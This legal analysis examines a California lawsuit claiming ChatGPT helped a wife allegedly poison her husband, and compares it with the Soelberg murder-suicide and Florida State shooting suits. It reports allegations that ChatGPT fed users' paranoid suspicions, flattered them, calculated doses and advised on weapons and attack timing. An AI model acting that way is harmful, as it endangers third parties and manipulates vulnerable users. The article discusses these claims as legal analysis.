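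Even under the lower standard of proof, James Gates needs an expert. When the cause of an injury is beyond common knowledge, California courts require expert testimony that the alleged cause more likely than not produced the injury. His expert would have to reach that opinion without knowing the drug or the dose, and without a test result or a doctor's notes. OpenAI could ask the judge to exclude the opinion as speculation. If the judge agreed, the claims for physical harm might never reach a jury.

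If the husband was not poisoned, OpenAI did not cause him physical injury. He could still seek damages for the distress of learning that his wife had allegedly planned to kill him with ChatGPT's help. But California limits negligence claims for distress without physical injury, and the claim would be worth less than one for a poisoning. The Unfair Competition Law would not help him much either, because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue under it, and a court can order repayment or a change in business practices but not damages.

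If jurors accept that someone poisoned him, they would probably have little trouble concluding that his wife did. Police allege that she researched drugs and had measuring equipment, and the complaint attributes the note to her. No public evidence points to anyone else. His lawyers would still have to explain how she got access to his drink on 18 August if the couple had already separated.

They may have to do so without her testimony. If she refuses to testify, California's Evidence Code forbids jurors to treat her refusal as evidence against her or OpenAI.

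### Connecting ChatGPT to the drink

California jurors decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it must be more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

ChatGPT could have contributed by giving Cheryl Gates information or by encouraging her. To show that it contributed through information, the plaintiff's lawyers need a reply that matches what she allegedly did. The reported chat screenshots concern oleander, and an answer about oleander would not have caused an illness that came from a prescription drug. The alleged dosage calculations could show the link if they concern a drug that police found in the home and date from before one of the illnesses.

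A lawsuit over a student's overdose claims a closer connection between ChatGPT's advice and the harm. Samuel Nelson's family alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of substances to him on the day he overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Those allegations are also unproven, but no published report places a ChatGPT reply that close in time to either of James Gates's illnesses.

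Encouragement from ChatGPT could matter even if it wasn't about the drug in question. If ChatGPT had spent weeks confirming to a wife that her husband was spying on her and meant to ruin her, it might have helped give her a motive, whatever method she used. But the one reported phrase of praise, about the autopsy question, is too little to show that ChatGPT changed what she was willing to do.

Foreseeability is easier to prove for misuse in general than for Cheryl Gates in particular. OpenAI plainly expected some people to ask ChatGPT for help in hurting others, because it had instructed the model not to give such help. It is much less certain that OpenAI could have recognised Gates as one of them, since she reportedly presented herself as the possible victim. A woman suing OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT has better evidence on this point. She alleges that she sent the company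 a notice identifying him as her stalker. No published report says that anyone warned OpenAI about Gates before police became involved.

A safer design is easy to describe. ChatGPT could have refused to discuss fatal amounts, offered only emergency advice, or passed the conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI's later safety changes would be some evidence that improvements were possible. California law bars using such changes to prove negligence but generally allows using them to prove a design defect, which is one reason for the plaintiff's lawyers to want both claims.

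They would also have to show that the safer design would have made a difference. A refusal might have stopped someone who depended on ChatGPT for a plan, but a person determined to poison her husband could have looked elsewhere, and police say Cheryl Gates also used other online tools. A system that alerted police to a credible threat might have prevented more harm than a refusal, but it would have had to recognise the threat before 12 July.

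### OpenAI's response and its likely defences

OpenAI's only known response to the lawsuit is a short public statement about banning the user and helping police, in which the company neither accepts nor denies that Cheryl Gates poisoned her husband. In court, OpenAI can argue both that she did not poison him and that, if she did, ChatGPT was not to blame.

The Daily Pioneer reports that chatbot companies in pending cases have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech and falls outside product liability law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much information about dangerous subjects, including most books about poisons. Plaintiffs usually reply that they are suing over how a company designed its software, and that a machine's output is not the expression of a human speaker.

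In an early ruling in May 2025, Anne C. Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Character.AI and its business partner Google settled a Florida case early in 2026, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. That was apparently the same lawsuit, and if so, no appeals court will review Conway's ruling. The ruling does not bind a judge in San Francisco.

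OpenAI would not necessarily be protected even if the output counted as speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no comparable admission.

The older law favours OpenAI on whether a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court in California rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who became seriously ill after relying on it to decide what was safe to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book were not a product. Conway drew a similar distinction, allowing product claims about the design of Character.AI's app but not about the ideas its chatbot expressed.

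That distinction complicates James Gates's case. An answer about how much oleander is fatal resembles a passage in the mushroom encyclopedia. Flattery and a persistent memory are easier to call features of a product, but harder to connect to a contaminated drink. His lawyers could argue that the design problem was that ChatGPT answered at all after a user had described a conflict with her husband. That argument would combine the information with the feature that let her obtain it.

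OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT only repeats what anyone could find. Fortune reported that OpenAI made this argument about the Florida State University shooting. It is mainly an argument about causation. If Cheryl Gates could have found the same facts in a library, ChatGPT may have made no difference. Plaintiffs can respond that a library book does not answer follow-up questions or apply its contents to a reader's plans, whereas ChatGPT allegedly did so by calculating dosages.

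The companies have also denied being directly responsible for their users' crimes. OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the university shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In California, someone else's crime can break the chain of causation, but generally not if the defendant should have foreseen that type of crime. Plaintiffs therefore point to OpenAI's safety rules as proof that it expected misuse. Since January 2026, California has barred AI developers from arguing that their systems caused harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. It is unclear whether the law covers conversations from 2025.

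Cheryl Gates's alleged role could reduce the damages OpenAI owes even if it does not defeat the claim. OpenAI could ask jurors to assign most of the fault to her. If they did, under California law OpenAI would owe only its own share of the damages for pain and emotional harm. Those damages would probably be the largest part of any award, since James Gates did not seek medical treatment.

### Two cases of undisputed violence

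By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits accusing it of harming consumers or causing deaths, including 30 new ones over a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Many of the suits concern people who harmed themselves. The cases over the Soelberg killing and the Florida State shooting are closer to James Gates's case because the person using ChatGPT allegedly attacked someone else.

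Police say that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their Connecticut home in August 2025 and then killed himself. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, Fortune reports. According to Courthouse News, the estate alleges that when a blinking printer disturbed Soelberg, ChatGPT told him it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device. *OpenAI Sued Again Over ChatGPT's Role In Murder-Suicide* (Kang, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, in California federal court, that blames the killing on negligent design.

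A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Fortune, prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on when and where to attack. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Others have sued in federal court, including a Pennsylvania woman injured in the attack, according to *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation in April 2026. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Mall, 2026), from another of the federal cases, opens with Uthmeier's remark that if ChatGPT were a person, it "would be facing charges for murder".

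| | Gates | Soelberg | Florida State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Illness of unproven cause | One person killed, besides Soelberg himself | Two people killed and six wounded |
| What ChatGPT allegedly did | Reinforced suspicion of a husband and gave practical information | Reinforced suspicion of a mother | Gave practical information |
| Main difficulty in blaming ChatGPT | No reported reply matches the alleged method and date | No public chat specifically about killing her | OpenAI says the facts were public and the replies did not encourage crime |

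James Gates makes the broadest accusation against ChatGPT, alleging that it both fed his wife's hostility and told her how to act on it. If the screenshots and chat log support him, his lawyers could have more to say about ChatGPT's conduct than the lawyers for Adams's estate. But the estate can start from a death that police investigated as a killing, and the Florida plaintiffs can start from a shooting with many victims. Their trials can focus on OpenAI's responsibility, while James Gates could lose before a jury considers it.

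News coverage can obscure the difference. A Tom's Guide headline counts his case as the tenth homicide that ChatGPT has allegedly abetted, although he survived and no court has found that anyone tried to kill him.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

California can place similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered this for twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and recommended San Francisco as the site (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, proceeding no. 5431). The twelve include the Raine and Shamblin cases and First County Bank's lawsuit over Adams's death.

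The order came nine months before James Gates's lawsuit, so it could not have included his case. The Daily Pioneer and V101.1 do not mention coordination in their November reports, and there is no public confirmation that his case has been added to the coordinated cases. Filing in San Francisco would not have added it automatically. In February, Murphy declined to include another case because the court had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice.

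James Gates's case would be a plausible addition to this group of cases. The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California for coordination argued that their cases involved the same defendants, product and version. They also expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each. Gates reportedly blames GPT-4o, and a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would matter as much to his case as to the others. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father and First County Bank opposed it.

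Joining the coordinated cases would let his lawyers share the cost of obtaining and studying OpenAI's records, but it could also delay his case. Murphy's order paused the original cases, and blocked discovery motions and challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over. Coordination could not settle what was in his drink, which no other plaintiff has a reason to investigate.

The available reports on *Gates v. OpenAI* date from the first days after he filed it on 5 November 2026 and mention no later filing. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, so OpenAI's response may not have been due until December. OpenAI could ask the court to dismiss some of the claims before it answers the individual allegations.

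### What discovery could add

In discovery, each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. James Gates's lawyers will want the full chat log, OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o and the records of its decision to ban the account.

Automated warnings could be especially useful evidence. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. If similar software flagged Cheryl Gates's questions before 12 July and nobody acted, the harm would look much more foreseeable. If it flagged nothing, OpenAI could say it had no sign of danger, and the plaintiff's lawyers could say the software was inadequate.

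OpenAI may refuse to hand over his wife's conversations without her consent, and courts have not settled how federal privacy law applies to chatbots. Judges can sometimes order a party to consent, but Cheryl Gates has not been reported to be a defendant. There is some precedent for obtaining the chats of people who are not part of a lawsuit. In the newspapers' copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details here would make the conversations of little use, so a judge would more likely restrict who could read them.

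OpenAI's lawyers can also ask James Gates for his medical history, his phone records and any messages he sent on the days he fell ill, and they can question him under oath about why he did not see a doctor. A message from 12 July in which he complained of a strange-tasting drink and sudden confusion would help his case more than almost anything in OpenAI's files.

Both sides will also want the Charlotte police file. They would probably need a court order, because North Carolina does not treat investigators' files as public records. Police could object if they still hoped to bring charges. The file should show what the term "foreign controlled substance" in the affidavit referred to, what James Gates gave detectives, and whether a laboratory ever tested it.
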